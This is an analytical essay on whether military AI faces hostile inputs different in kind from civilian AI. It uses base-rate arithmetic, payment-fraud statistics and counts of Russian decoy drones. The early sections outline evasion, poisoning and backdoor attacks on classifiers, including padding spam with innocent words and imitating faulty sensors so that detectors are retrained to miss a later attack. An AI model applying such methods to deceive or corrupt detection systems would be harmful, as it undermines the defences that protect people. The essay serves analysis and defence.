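# Hostile Inputs in Military and Civilian AI: A Difference in Kind or in Degree?

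## The claim about war and the proposed test

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise objects, forecast events, advise commanders or steer machines. Much of it sorts things into categories, as does much civilian software. A program on a drone labels shapes in a video as trucks, tanks or houses. A bank's program labels payments as genuine or fraudulent, and a mail provider's program labels messages as spam or ordinary mail. In all of these cases, some people try to make the program choose the wrong label.

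People who regard military AI as uniquely dangerous often argue that it is not comparable to civilian AI. They say that in war an enemy constantly uses every available means to shape what the sensors record, while a civilian system meets an attacker only now and then. If they are right, battlefield AI faces a pressure unlike anything in civilian life.

Civilian use produces evidence about how often AI systems fail and which defences work. If war is as different as the claim requires, that evidence may not apply to weapons and targeting. A vision system that has driven cars safely for years could fail in its first week of picking out targets, because nobody on the road was trying to fool it. If the claim is false, armies can use tests and defences developed by banks and email providers, and anyone who wants stricter rules for weapons needs a different argument for them.

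### How a classifier works and how people attack it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a payment, an email, a login or a radar track, to one of a fixed set of categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the life of such a program into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, developers supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce its "loss", a score for how far the model's answers are from the supplied ones.

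In a simple spam filter, those numbers might be weights on words. Suppose training has given "lottery" a weight of 3 and "winner" a weight of 2, because both appear mostly in spam, and "agenda" a weight of −2. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total reaches 4. A message with "lottery" and "winner" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. An image classifier works on pixels and has far more weights, but its training also produces a boundary that divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each category. Once deployed, the model receives new inputs without answers attached and assigns each one the category of the region where it falls.

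In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the deployed model alone and changes the input until it falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Our spammer adds the word "agenda", the total drops to 3, and the message goes through with its offer intact. Vassilev and colleagues trace such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to attack more complex models, by calculating which small changes to an input shift the model's output most. Later researchers made a classifier misread road signs with black and white stickers and defeated face recognition with printed spectacle frames. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the results doesn't need to know how the model works inside, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries.

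In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the examples used to train a model. In one early attack on spam filters, the attacker padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, such as "agenda". Once the filter's owner trains it on those messages, it treats such words as stronger signs of spam and begins to block genuine office mail, until it is no longer worth using. A subtler version, the backdoor, works on images. The attacker puts a small patch on some of the training pictures and gives them all the same false label, so that the model gives that label to any later picture with the patch.

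A hostile input is any input that originates with an opponent. A crafted input is a hostile input that the opponent has made or altered to mislead the system. Many hostile inputs are not crafted. For example, a column of enemy tanks on an open road produces hostile inputs, but these are crafted only if the enemy has disguised the tanks, such as with frames that give them the outline of lorries.

### Two accounts of the battlefield

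Kott (2018) gave an early and clear statement of the claim about war in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*. Kott worked at the US Army Research Laboratory but wrote in his own name, not the Army's. He pictured a battlefield full of networked sensors, robots and munitions, and argued that these would have to operate in an "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world". In a randomly dangerous world, things like fog, rubble and broken lenses cause errors, but in a hostile world somebody chooses which errors to cause.

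Kott expected the enemy to destroy devices with gunfire or directed energy, to jam the channels between them, to feed them misleading information and, perhaps most dangerously in his view, to plant malware on them. Because tactics on both sides would keep changing, a system would have to learn from very few examples, hardly any with useful labels and some planted by the enemy.

He wrote that commercial question-answering programs did well on large, stable and fairly accurate bodies of text such as encyclopedias, but did not work on battlefield data, which changes quickly and which an adversary has distorted by concealment and deception. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) also compared battlefield images with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that set off much of the modern progress in image recognition. Each ImageNet picture has one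 main subject, while battlefield images are full of half-hidden objects and ambiguous detections.

Both papers describe the limits of machine learning as they stood in 2018 and 2019, but their argument about the enemy does not depend on those limits. It is weaker because neither paper includes any counts, and because their civilian cases, such as an encyclopedia, are about the least hostile available. A benefits office has many more people trying to deceive it. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed the camera images and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment money that was not theirs. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving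 licences past the same service, as part of a fraud scheme worth 2.5 million dollars.

By Kott's own description, this civilian setting is an intentionally hostile world. His phrase distinguishes settings that have an opponent from those that don't, which is not the same as distinguishing war from peace. Defending the stronger claim, that war is unlike anything civilian, requires showing that the army's opponent does something the benefit fraudster does not, or does the same things so much more that the two are no longer comparable. The figure of 80,000 attempts doesn't help much either way, because it comes without the total number of checks.

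By contrast, Kunertova (2026) concludes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that AI in military systems creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Enemies can poison training data, blind or spoof sensors, steal a model's weights, or cut the cables and power on which it runs, and most of these threats are familiar to people who defend computer networks. Kunertova argues that the difference lies in the consequences, because once commanders depend on these systems, interference with them can reduce NATO's ability to see, decide and act under pressure.

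The finding is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, since it comes from desk research, expert interviews, one closed workshop and a set of future scenarios. It also varies somewhat across those scenarios. In the one Kunertova considers most plausible, the vulnerabilities stay familiar and can be managed with disciplined cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply. In a less likely and more dangerous scenario, rapid and widespread adoption creates new vulnerabilities because humans are too little involved in decisions.

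Kunertova compares military AI with cyber risk, which already includes what states do to each other's military networks, rather than with civilian AI. A weakness can be familiar from cyberspace and still be attacked far more often, or by far more capable people, in war than in any civilian use. Kunertova's verdict concerns the types of weakness, while Kott's concerns the opponent who exploits them. Vassilev and colleagues write separately that the chance of failure rises as systems go into adversarial settings, and that the consequences grow more dire as the stakes rise. Even if military AI has no new type of weakness and its failures do more harm, that doesn't settle whether it faces more frequent or more capable attacks than any civilian system.

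There is little field evidence. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says in its description of the SABER programme that researchers typically test attacks on AI under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, that nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and that the operational security risks of battlefield AI remain "largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in a 2025 DARPA news item that no well-developed capability exists to assess AI systems already in the field for vulnerabilities. This makes it hard to be confident about whether the battlefield is uniquely harsh.

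### Degree, kind and three measures

Two settings differ in degree when they have more or less of the same property and intermediate cases are possible. A quiet road and a busy road differ in degree because both carry cars, and a third road could carry any number in between. Two settings differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, or when one lies beyond a threshold where behaviour changes. The card games patience and poker differ in kind because poker has an opponent, and making patience harder would not add one. The threshold version is easier to miss because it starts as a difference in degree. If more and more cars join the busy road, at some point the traffic stops flowing. Philosophers have stricter accounts of what makes a kind, but this working sense is enough to start the comparison.

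The claim that war differs in kind is very hard to check if it is stated only as an impression. It can be checked by assigning values to properties that battlefield and civilian settings could both have, then comparing them. Kott's description suggests three such properties: how much of the input the enemy produces, how quickly that input changes, and how much of the surroundings the enemy controls. This test is a proposal and has not been established as a method.

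The crafted share is the fraction of all inputs that are crafted. If some civilian systems have shares in the same range as a wartime sensor, or if real settings fill the whole range between low and high, that favours a difference in degree. A difference in kind would require the military share to lie beyond any found in civilian life, and systems to behave differently at that level, as the crowded road does.

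The speed of change is how fast the mix of inputs, or the right answer to them, shifts over time, especially when an opponent is reacting to the system. The evidence would favour a difference in degree if fraudsters change their methods as quickly as soldiers do, and a difference in kind if only wartime enemies change theirs faster than any defender can gather examples and retrain. Speed also affects poisoning, because a defender who retrains often on fresh data gives the attacker more chances to corrupt that data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on readings from the running plant. An intruder can imitate faulty sensors so that a later, real attack goes unnoticed.

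Scene control is how much of what the sensors record the opponent can arrange, from one object up to the whole view. A spammer writes one message and doesn't control the rest of the inbox. The man in the wig controlled his own appearance but not the service that assessed it. An army can move its vehicles, set out decoys and send false signals. If enemies in war can arrange the entire view and no civilian attacker can, that favours a difference in kind. If both usually control only part of it, even if one controls more, that favours a difference in degree. Armies may manage less in practice than they could in principle. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, found in 2022 that attacks meant to hide objects are less feasible than published research implies.

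The test is about deceiving classifiers, where the claim about what an enemy "shapes" has its clearest meaning. Some of what Kott and Kunertova worry about therefore falls outside all three measures. Malware on a drone's computer, a severed undersea cable and a stolen copy of the model are not inputs to a classifier. The people Kunertova consulted judged humans, who can be phished and have cognitive biases, to be more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computing hardware.

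"Unlike anything in civilian life" covers every civilian setting, so a single one that matched war on all three measures would refute the claim. A match on only one measure would not, because a defender of the claim could reply that war is special in combining them. "War" is also a broad term. Armed forces use AI to draft routine reports and to predict when parts will need maintenance, and Kunertova thought an adversary was comparatively unlikely to attack NATO over maintenance prediction. The test therefore has to compare particular systems, such as a classifier that picks out vehicles for a drone and one that screens card payments, and count the inputs each receives.

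## How to count hostile inputs

The hostile share is H/N, where N is the number of inputs a system has to judge and H is the number of hostile ones. The crafted share is C/N, where C is the number of crafted inputs.

Both fractions depend on four choices: the unit (what counts as one input), the time window, the stage of processing at which inputs are counted, and whether to count everything the opponent sent or only what the opponent crafted. Two analysts observing the same raid could both calculate correctly and still report crafted shares that differ almost thirtyfold.

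### One invented night of air defence

The numbers in this example are invented. A radar station monitors the sky near a city. Its software joins successive echoes from the same object into a "track", which a classifier then labels. One night the station records 1,000 tracks. Of these, 760 are clutter (birds, rain and reflections from the ground), 40 are friendly drones and 200 are enemy drones. Of the enemy drones, 124 carry explosives and fly undisguised. The other 76 are decoys, cheap unarmed aircraft that look like the armed ones on radar and are meant to make the defenders waste missiles.

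The decoys are the only crafted inputs. Their share depends on which tracks are counted, even though the enemy's actions are the same. They make up 76 of all 1,000 tracks, or 7.6%. If a filter removes the clutter before classification, 240 tracks remain and the decoys' share is 76/240, about 32%. Among the enemy's 200 drones, it is 76/200, or 38%.

The 38% is a fraction of the hostile inputs only, and it measures how often this enemy uses deception. No classifier receives only enemy drones, because something would first have to separate them from everything else without error. The civilian counterpart of the 38% is the fraction of fraudulent payments that thieves have disguised. Comparing the 38% with the fraction of all payments that are fraudulent would make war look far harsher than banking merely by changing N.

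The figures also depend on the unit counted and the period covered. Suppose the radar picks up each drone 60 times and each piece of clutter only six times. An analyst who counts echoes instead of tracks then has 18,960 inputs, 4,560 of them from decoys, which is a crafted share of 24%. If the enemy sends nothing on the other six nights of the week, and the station records 800 tracks of clutter and friendly drones on each of them, decoys make up 76 of the week's 5,800 tracks, or 1.3%.

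| What the analyst counts | Hostile share | Crafted share |
|---|---|---|
| All tracks, one night | 20% | 7.6% |
| Tracks left after the filter removes clutter | 83% | 32% |
| Enemy drones only | 100% | 38% |
| Radar echoes, one night | 63% | 24% |
| All tracks, whole week | 3.4% | 1.3% |

A comparison between systems should count whatever each classifier labels, at the point where it labels it, because that is where it makes its errors. Here that gives 32% during the raid. The weekly figure is right for other purposes, such as estimating how many false alarms the crew will face in a month.

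### The same choices in civilian systems

Intrusion detection, the search of a computer network's records for signs of a break-in, has the same difficulty with units. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The hostile share is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Bundling the records into groups of ten doesn't change it, because both H and N shrink tenfold. But if the unit were the user account, and the two intruders used different accounts among the office's two dozen or so, the hostile share that day would be about 8%. If the unit were the day, it would be 100%. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and acknowledged that the article partly avoided it by fixing the unit at ten records.

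With card payments, the length of the time window can also change the hostile share. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020) note in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* that frauds tend to come in bursts of several transactions within a short time. If 1,000 cards each make 20 payments a month, and a thief makes five of those 20,000 payments on one stolen card, the hostile share is 0.025% of payments and 0.1% of cards. If the thief does the same with a different card every month, then over a year the share of payments stays at 0.025% while the share of cards rises to 1.2%. Lucas and Jurgovsky found no consensus on which time intervals to use when summarising an account's activity. Researchers mostly pick days, weeks or months by rule of thumb.

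The hostile share of inputs depends on the stage at which they are counted, because earlier filtering can raise or lower it. A radar filter that removes harmless tracks raises the hostile share at the next stage. A mail provider that refuses connections from known spam servers removes hostile messages, which lowers the share that reaches its classifier. A low share at the classifier may therefore mean that few people attack the system, or that many do and an earlier defence stops most of them.

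H is also hard to observe. In the payment data that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, investigators label a transaction as fraud after consulting the cardholder, and the labels arrive about a week late on average. An attack that nobody notices is counted as harmless. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that correcting for this may require estimating how common unknown attacks are, which means guessing at the quantity being measured.

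### Senders who are not enemies

Many people shape inputs to suit a classifier without being anyone's enemy. Search-engine optimisation, for example, means writing and arranging web pages so that search engines rank them higher. It ranges from a baker putting "bakery in Leeds" in a page's title, through pages that repeat common search phrases around very little content, to pages filled with invisible text about popular but unrelated subjects. The crafted share of the web is enormous if every tuned page counts as crafted, but almost none of it is crafted if only an enemy can craft an input.

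A workable criterion is whether the sender gains from the system's mistake. A baker gains when a search engine correctly recognises the bakery from its page title, so the title is not a crafted input. Invisible text on a web page helps the sender only if the search engine gets the page wrong, so it counts as crafted. Card thieves and decoy builders also gain from mistakes, so their inputs count too.

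The criterion won't settle every case, because it requires a judgement about what the sender wants, and the padded pages could be counted either way. A fair count would give two figures, one with the doubtful cases and one without. Military inputs include doubtful cases too. A smuggler who switches off a ship's location transmitter to avoid customs confuses a navy's picture of the sea without working for the enemy. Counting the doubtful cases from the web but not those from the navy would bias the comparison towards finding no difference, and the reverse would bias it towards finding a large one.

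### Weighting by value

A plain count gives a two-dollar fraud the same weight as a two-million-dollar fraud. To weight the share by value, an analyst assigns each input a value and divides the total for the hostile inputs by the total for all inputs. If a bank handles 9,998 honest payments of $50 and two fraudulent ones of $500, the hostile share is 0.02% by count and about 0.2% by value.

The crafted share depends on how the analyst weights the inputs. In the air-defence example, weighting each drone by the explosive it carries gives a share of zero, since decoys carry none. Weighting each drone by the missiles fired at it, one per drone, gives 38%. The first weighting measures the damage the drones could do, and the second measures the missiles the defenders use up because of the deception, so an analyst should say which loss the comparison concerns before choosing the weights.

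### What the share does to a detector

A detector with a 99% hit rate raises an alarm for 99 of every 100 hostile inputs. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also raises an alarm for one of every 100 harmless inputs. If 0.015% of inputs are hostile, then 150 of every 1,000,000 are hostile, and the detector catches 148.5 of them on average. The other 999,850 are harmless and produce about 9,998 false alarms. Only about 1.5% of the roughly 10,147 alarms are real.

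This calculation is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. With p for the hostile share, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

The numerator is the fraction of all inputs that raise real alarms, and the denominator is the fraction that raise any alarm. At a share of 40%, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and the denominator is 0.396 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.402, so about 98.5% of alarms are real. The number of misses per 1,000 inputs is 1,000 × p × (1 − h), or 0.0015 at the low share and 4 at the high one.

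| Hostile share | Alarms that are real | False alarms per 1,000 inputs | Misses per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 1.5% | 10.0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 50% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 92% | 9.0 | 1 |
| 40% | 98.5% | 6.0 | 4 |

The detector is the same in every row. When the share of hostile inputs is low, its owner can trust it when it raises no alarm, since it misses about one input in 670,000, but cannot trust its alarms. When the share is high, the owner can trust its alarms, but about one in 150 of the inputs it clears is hostile.

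People looking for something rare tend to overlook its rarity, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. In the imagined office network, where the share is 0.002%, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

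The office was hypothetical, and Axelsson called its probabilities subjective. The argument also depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson borrowed evidence on this from studies of operators in other settings, such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The arithmetic still holds, and it mattered in practice at the time because several detectors that other researchers had tested had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for that office.

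The problem remained more than twenty years later. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small pieces into which networks divide data. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher, who works at the US Army Research Laboratory, adds that the unit matters here too, since counting whole sessions between machines gives lower totals than counting packets.

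Test data can hide this problem. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the items were attacks, far more than in real traffic. On such a set, 98.5% of the 99% detector's alarms would be real, but only 1.5% would be real for a customer whose traffic contained 0.015% attacks. Accuracy, the fraction of all inputs that a system labels correctly, would not reveal this drop, because at the lower share a program that never raises an alarm is 99.985% accurate and the detector only 99%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, surveyed the researchers who wrote 30 leading security papers, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy is common in their field.

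The same arithmetic makes a low share hard to measure. If 0.015% of inputs were hostile, an analyst who counted every alarm as a hostile input would put the share at about 1%, nearly 70 times too high. The analyst could subtract the expected false alarms, but then a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would distort the estimate. If the true rate were 1% and the analyst believed it was 0.99%, the corrected estimate would be 0.025% instead of 0.015%. At a share of 40%, the same error would make almost no difference. So a reported share of a few hundredths of a percent deserves more suspicion than one of 30 or 40%, at least when it comes from a detector and not from confirmed cases.

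Axelsson considered a much higher share but dismissed it, writing that if intrusions reached 30% or more of network activity, the office would "no doubt have a serious problem on its hands". The invented radar station has a hostile share of 83% after filtering, and handling hostile inputs is its job. Most of its alarms would be real, and the crew would have to worry about running out of missiles and about the few armed drones that the classifier had cleared.

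### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and their owners choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more hostile inputs and raises more false alarms. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), researchers looking for malicious computer commands got far more false alarms than they expected and traced them to the base rate of malicious commands. They still advised against tightening the detector much further, because they would rather have human analysts sift through false alarms than miss real attacks. Whether that is the right decision depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each do.

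Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and q the probability that a particular input is hostile, given everything the detector has measured about it. Flagging the input costs (1 − q)F on average, and letting it through costs qM. The rule that Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, take from decision analysis is to flag it when the first is smaller than the second. Rearranged, that means flagging whenever

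q > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treating an input as hostile is 10%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the same result for calibrated scores, meaning that one in ten inputs with a score of 10% is hostile.

The share seems to have vanished from the formula, but it is inside q. Suppose the detector's evidence about an input is L times as common among hostile inputs as among harmless ones. Bayes' rule says that the odds of the input being hostile are L × p/(1 − p), so the rule becomes to flag whenever

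L > (F/M) × (1 − p)/p.

When misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the evidence must favour "hostile" by more than 6,600 to one to justify flagging an input if 0.015% of inputs are hostile, but by only 1.5 to one if 40% are. Provost and Fawcett derive the same expression as a rate of exchange between hits and false alarms. When harmless inputs outnumber hostile ones by five to one and the two mistakes are equally harmful, loosening the threshold is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least five extra points of hits. If a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false alarm, a fifth of a point is enough.

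Alarms from the 99% detector are 99 times as common among hostile inputs as among harmless ones. When 0.015% of inputs are hostile, harmless inputs outnumber them by more than 6,600 to one, so if a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to ignore every alarm. Acting on alarms becomes the better policy once a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm. When 40% of inputs are hostile, acting on alarms is better even if the two errors are equally bad, and the difficulty is what to do about inputs that raise no alarm. If a miss is more than about 150 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to treat those inputs as hostile too. An air-defence crew following that policy would fire on its own drones unless it had some other way to recognise them.

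Costs can also differ from one input to the next. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a card-payment example in which approving a fraud loses the whole amount, approving an honest payment earns 2% of it, refusing an honest payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraud brings a $20 benefit. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%, even though a payment just past 2% is very probably honest.

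Elkan also proved how to correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining it when p, the share of hostile inputs, changes. The correction divides the classifier's odds by the old p/(1 − p) and multiplies them by the new one. If developers train a model on equal numbers of hostile and harmless inputs and it gives some input a 99% chance of being hostile, the correct figure at a share of 0.015% is about 1.5%. Owners may need to make this correction often, since Provost and Fawcett note that the amount of fraud changes monthly. The proof assumes that only the share changes, and that hostile and harmless inputs each look the same as before.

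Under that assumption, the odds that an alarm is real and the owner's losses both change without jumps as the share of hostile inputs, p, rises from 0.015% to 40%. The odds are always 99 times p/(1 − p), and misses rise in a straight line. The best policy switches at certain points, but losses don't jump there. With equal costs, for example, the owner should ignore alarms below a share of 1% and heed them above it, and at exactly 1% both policies produce ten mistakes per 1,000 inputs. As the share rises, alarms gradually become easier to believe and the absence of an alarm becomes harder to believe.

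An opponent can break the assumption by changing methods. Better decoys or disguises lower the hit rate, and attacking more or less often changes the hostile share. If the hit rate fell from 99% to 50%, misses would rise from 4 to 200 per 1,000 inputs even if the hostile share stayed at 40%.

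## Measured shares in payments, email, logins and air defence

### Card fraud after the banks' defences

European payment companies have to report fraud to national authorities, usually every six months, so payments are better measured than most civilian settings. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, and the European Central Bank, 17.06 million of about 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent. That is 0.015%, or one payment in 6,500. The figures cover payments made anywhere in the world with cards from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In every half-year from 2022 to 2024, the share was between 0.014% and 0.016%.

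Fraud's share of card payments is 0.033% by value, double its share by number, because the average fraudulent card payment was €76 and the average card payment only €36. Fraud made up 0.002% of credit transfers, which send money from one bank account to another, by number but 0.001% by value, because the average fraudulent transfer was €2,155 and the average transfer €5,370. Across cards, transfers, direct debits, cash withdrawals and electronic money together, fraud came to €4.2 billion, about 0.002% of the money moved. Transfers dominate that total, so it is a poor guide to card fraud. A comparison of war with "payments" could therefore correctly use either 0.002% or 0.033%, which is about sixteen times as large.

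Remote payments, usually made online, accounted for about 18% of card payments in 2024 but about 83% of the fraudulent ones. Fraud made up 0.068% of remote card payments, roughly one in 1,500, and 0.003% of payments in person, roughly one in 33,000. If a bank used a separate classifier for each, the share of hostile inputs would be 22 times as high for remote payments. Fraud rates also differed by country, at 0.034% of payments on French cards and 0.004% on Polish ones. Card payments to or from places outside the area had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones.

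A stable average can also hide a change in one type of payment. Over the three years, the number of instant transfers, which reach the other account within seconds, rose by 98% in a group of EU countries, while the number of frauds among them rose by 175%. The hostile share of instant transfers therefore rose by almost 40%, but the share for all payments together stayed at about 0.002% throughout.

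These careful statistics still contain mistakes. In one place the EBA and ECB put the fraud share of direct debits, payments that a company collects from a customer's account, at 0.013% by number. That is higher than any country's rate in the same column, so the 0.0004% given elsewhere must be right. Even that figure may be too low, because banks don't have to ask whether fraud was the reason for a refund in the first eight weeks, which may leave many fraudulent direct debits unreported.

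A much bigger omission is that none of these figures includes the frauds that banks stopped. Under the rules for the returns, EBA's *Guidelines on reporting requirements for fraud data under Article 96(6) PSD2* (2018), payment companies must report only payments that have gone through and leave out fraud that they blocked beforehand on suspicion. A consolidated version from 2020 has the same scope. So 0.015% is the hostile share of the payments that banks let through, while a fraud classifier also judges the payments that it refuses.

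The more fraud a classifier stops, the more the hostile share of its inputs exceeds the share among completed payments. If banks' defences stopped half of all attempted card frauds, the hostile share of attempted payments would be about 0.03%. At 90% it would be about 0.15%, and at 99% about 1.5%. For the share to reach 40%, thieves would have had to attempt some 74 billion frauds in 2024, two for every three payments that went through, and the banks would have had to stop all but about one in 4,300. That is hard to believe for the system as a whole. But the EBA and ECB suggest that some thieves test large volumes of card numbers, and most of those attempts would fail and never enter the statistics. An online shop targeted by such a thief could have a hostile share above 40% for an hour.

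The returns also don't separate crafted frauds from the rest, because payment companies sort fraud by how the thief got the money. In about 97% of card frauds the thief issued the payment order, often with stolen card details. In credit transfers the victim more often issued it, after a thief had posed as somebody trustworthy. Such cases grew from 55% of fraudulent transfers in 2023 to 71% in 2024. They are hard to classify as hostile inputs, since an honest customer sends the payment from the usual device with the right password. It seems fair to count them as hostile, because the thief chose the amount and the destination. But neither category shows whether the thief did anything to mislead the bank's classifier, such as keeping the amount small. The EBA and ECB think that some thieves do this, but they give no number. The crafted share of card payments that went through is therefore between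 zero and 0.015%.

### Email and logins

Email has a larger share of hostile inputs than card payments by any plausible count. If only one message in a hundred were spam, the share would be 65 times that of card payments, and sellers of mail filters usually publish estimates in the tens of percent. But these sellers gain if the threat looks large, and they see mainly their own customers' mail. Their estimates also depend on whether they count messages before or after any earlier filtering. And some spam isn't crafted to fool a filter, such as unwanted advertisements that a shop sends under its own name, in plain words.

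The hostile share of logins also depends on what is counted, and attacks come in bursts. Attackers collect usernames and passwords stolen from one company and use software to try each pair at other companies, because many people reuse passwords. In an invented example, an online shop's customers log in 50,000 times a day, and one day an attacker tries two million stolen pairs. Hostile attempts make up 97.6% of login attempts that day and, if there are no other attacks, 9.9% over the whole year. If one pair in 200 works, the attacker gets into 10,000 accounts, and hostile logins make up 0.05% of the year's successful ones.

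All three figures describe the same attack correctly. Someone arguing that the internet is a battlefield would quote the first, and a shop reassuring its customers would quote the third. The third is the most comparable to the European card figures, which cover only successful payments over a half-year or a year. The first is the fair comparison with a radar station during a raid.

Abuse of chatbots is a newer case. AI companies run classifiers over conversations to find people who want help with fraud, malware or weapons. If a company publishes only the number of accounts it has closed, readers can't calculate a share, because they don't know the total. The same is true of the 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's face recognition. If the company publishes the proportion of conversations its classifier flagged, nearly all of those may be harmless because of the base-rate problem. To estimate the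 hostile share, somebody has to check a sample of the flagged conversations, and preferably some of the others too.

### Decoys among Russian drones

The most detailed public counts from war cover the drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Many are Shaheds, an Iranian design with an explosive warhead that Russia builds under the name Geran. Cheaper drones, mostly Gerberas, fly with them to distract the defenders and use up their ammunition. The Ukrainian Air Force reports how many drones arrive, and since 8 September 2025 official sources have also given an approximate number of armed "strike" drones among them.

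Anokhin (2026) added up these reports for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066 (40%) were decoys. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, by the data analyst Marcus Welsch, gives the same total but puts the decoys at 38%.

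The gap between 40% and 38% is about 115 drones, and it matters mainly because the two monitors also disagree about the direction of change. Anokhin's numbers show the decoys' share rising from 38% in November to 40% in December, while Welsch found that it fell slightly. A change of two or three points from one month to the next is therefore too small to distinguish from measurement error.

Their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start from the Ukrainian Air Force's reports. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* quotes Yurii Ihnat, the head of the Air Force's communications department, giving the same split of 60% strike drones and 40% decoys on television. All three figures are probably versions of one estimate. The Air Force has good reason to want an accurate number, since it has to decide what to fire at, but outsiders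 can't easily check it.

Anokhin's table for 2025 also gives numbers of strike drones for January to August, before official figures separated them from decoys. These numbers are estimates that assume strike drones made up 59% of launches in every month, the average for September to December, so they can't be used to measure the decoys' share. In the measured series, which begins in September 2025, decoys made up between 38% and 43% of launches each month through December.

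The decoy share varies more on single nights. On the night of 5–6 December Russia launched 653 drones, about 300 of them strike drones, so about 54% were decoys. On 22–23 December it launched 635, about 400 of them strike drones, so about 37% were decoys. The official strike-drone counts are round numbers, and the shares are sensitive to the rounding. Another 50 strike drones on 5–6 December would have lowered the decoy share to 46%. Anokhin finds that decoys usually make up a larger share of mass attacks than of small, targeted ones, where strike drones can reach 80% of the total.

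The figures for 2026 are patchier, but most lie in the same range. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counts 6,583 launches in April, including 4,335 strike drones made at Russia's Alabuga factory. Decoys made up 34% of launches if all the others were decoys, and less if some were armed drones from other factories. For May, Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the work of the analyst Clément Molin, puts decoys at 30–40% of launches. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, another Ukrainian report, gives 35–40% for large attacks.

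Frontliner also reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, which would make decoys 45% of production. These figures are planned, not measured, and Russia appears to have fallen well short of an earlier plan. Ukrainian military intelligence believed that Russia meant to build about 79,700 long-range drones in 2025, but Welsch counted only about 54,700 drone attacks that year.

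The most recent figure sets only an upper limit on the share of decoys among Russian drones. *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* (UA.News) reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22–28 November 2026, 1,126 of them jet-powered Shaheds. The remaining 41% or so included conventional Shaheds as well as decoys, so the decoy share was below 41%, perhaps far below. For the whole of November, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, by the pseudonymous analyst Owl Insight (2026), puts jet-powered drones at about 44% of 6,421 launches, which sets a looser limit of about 56%.

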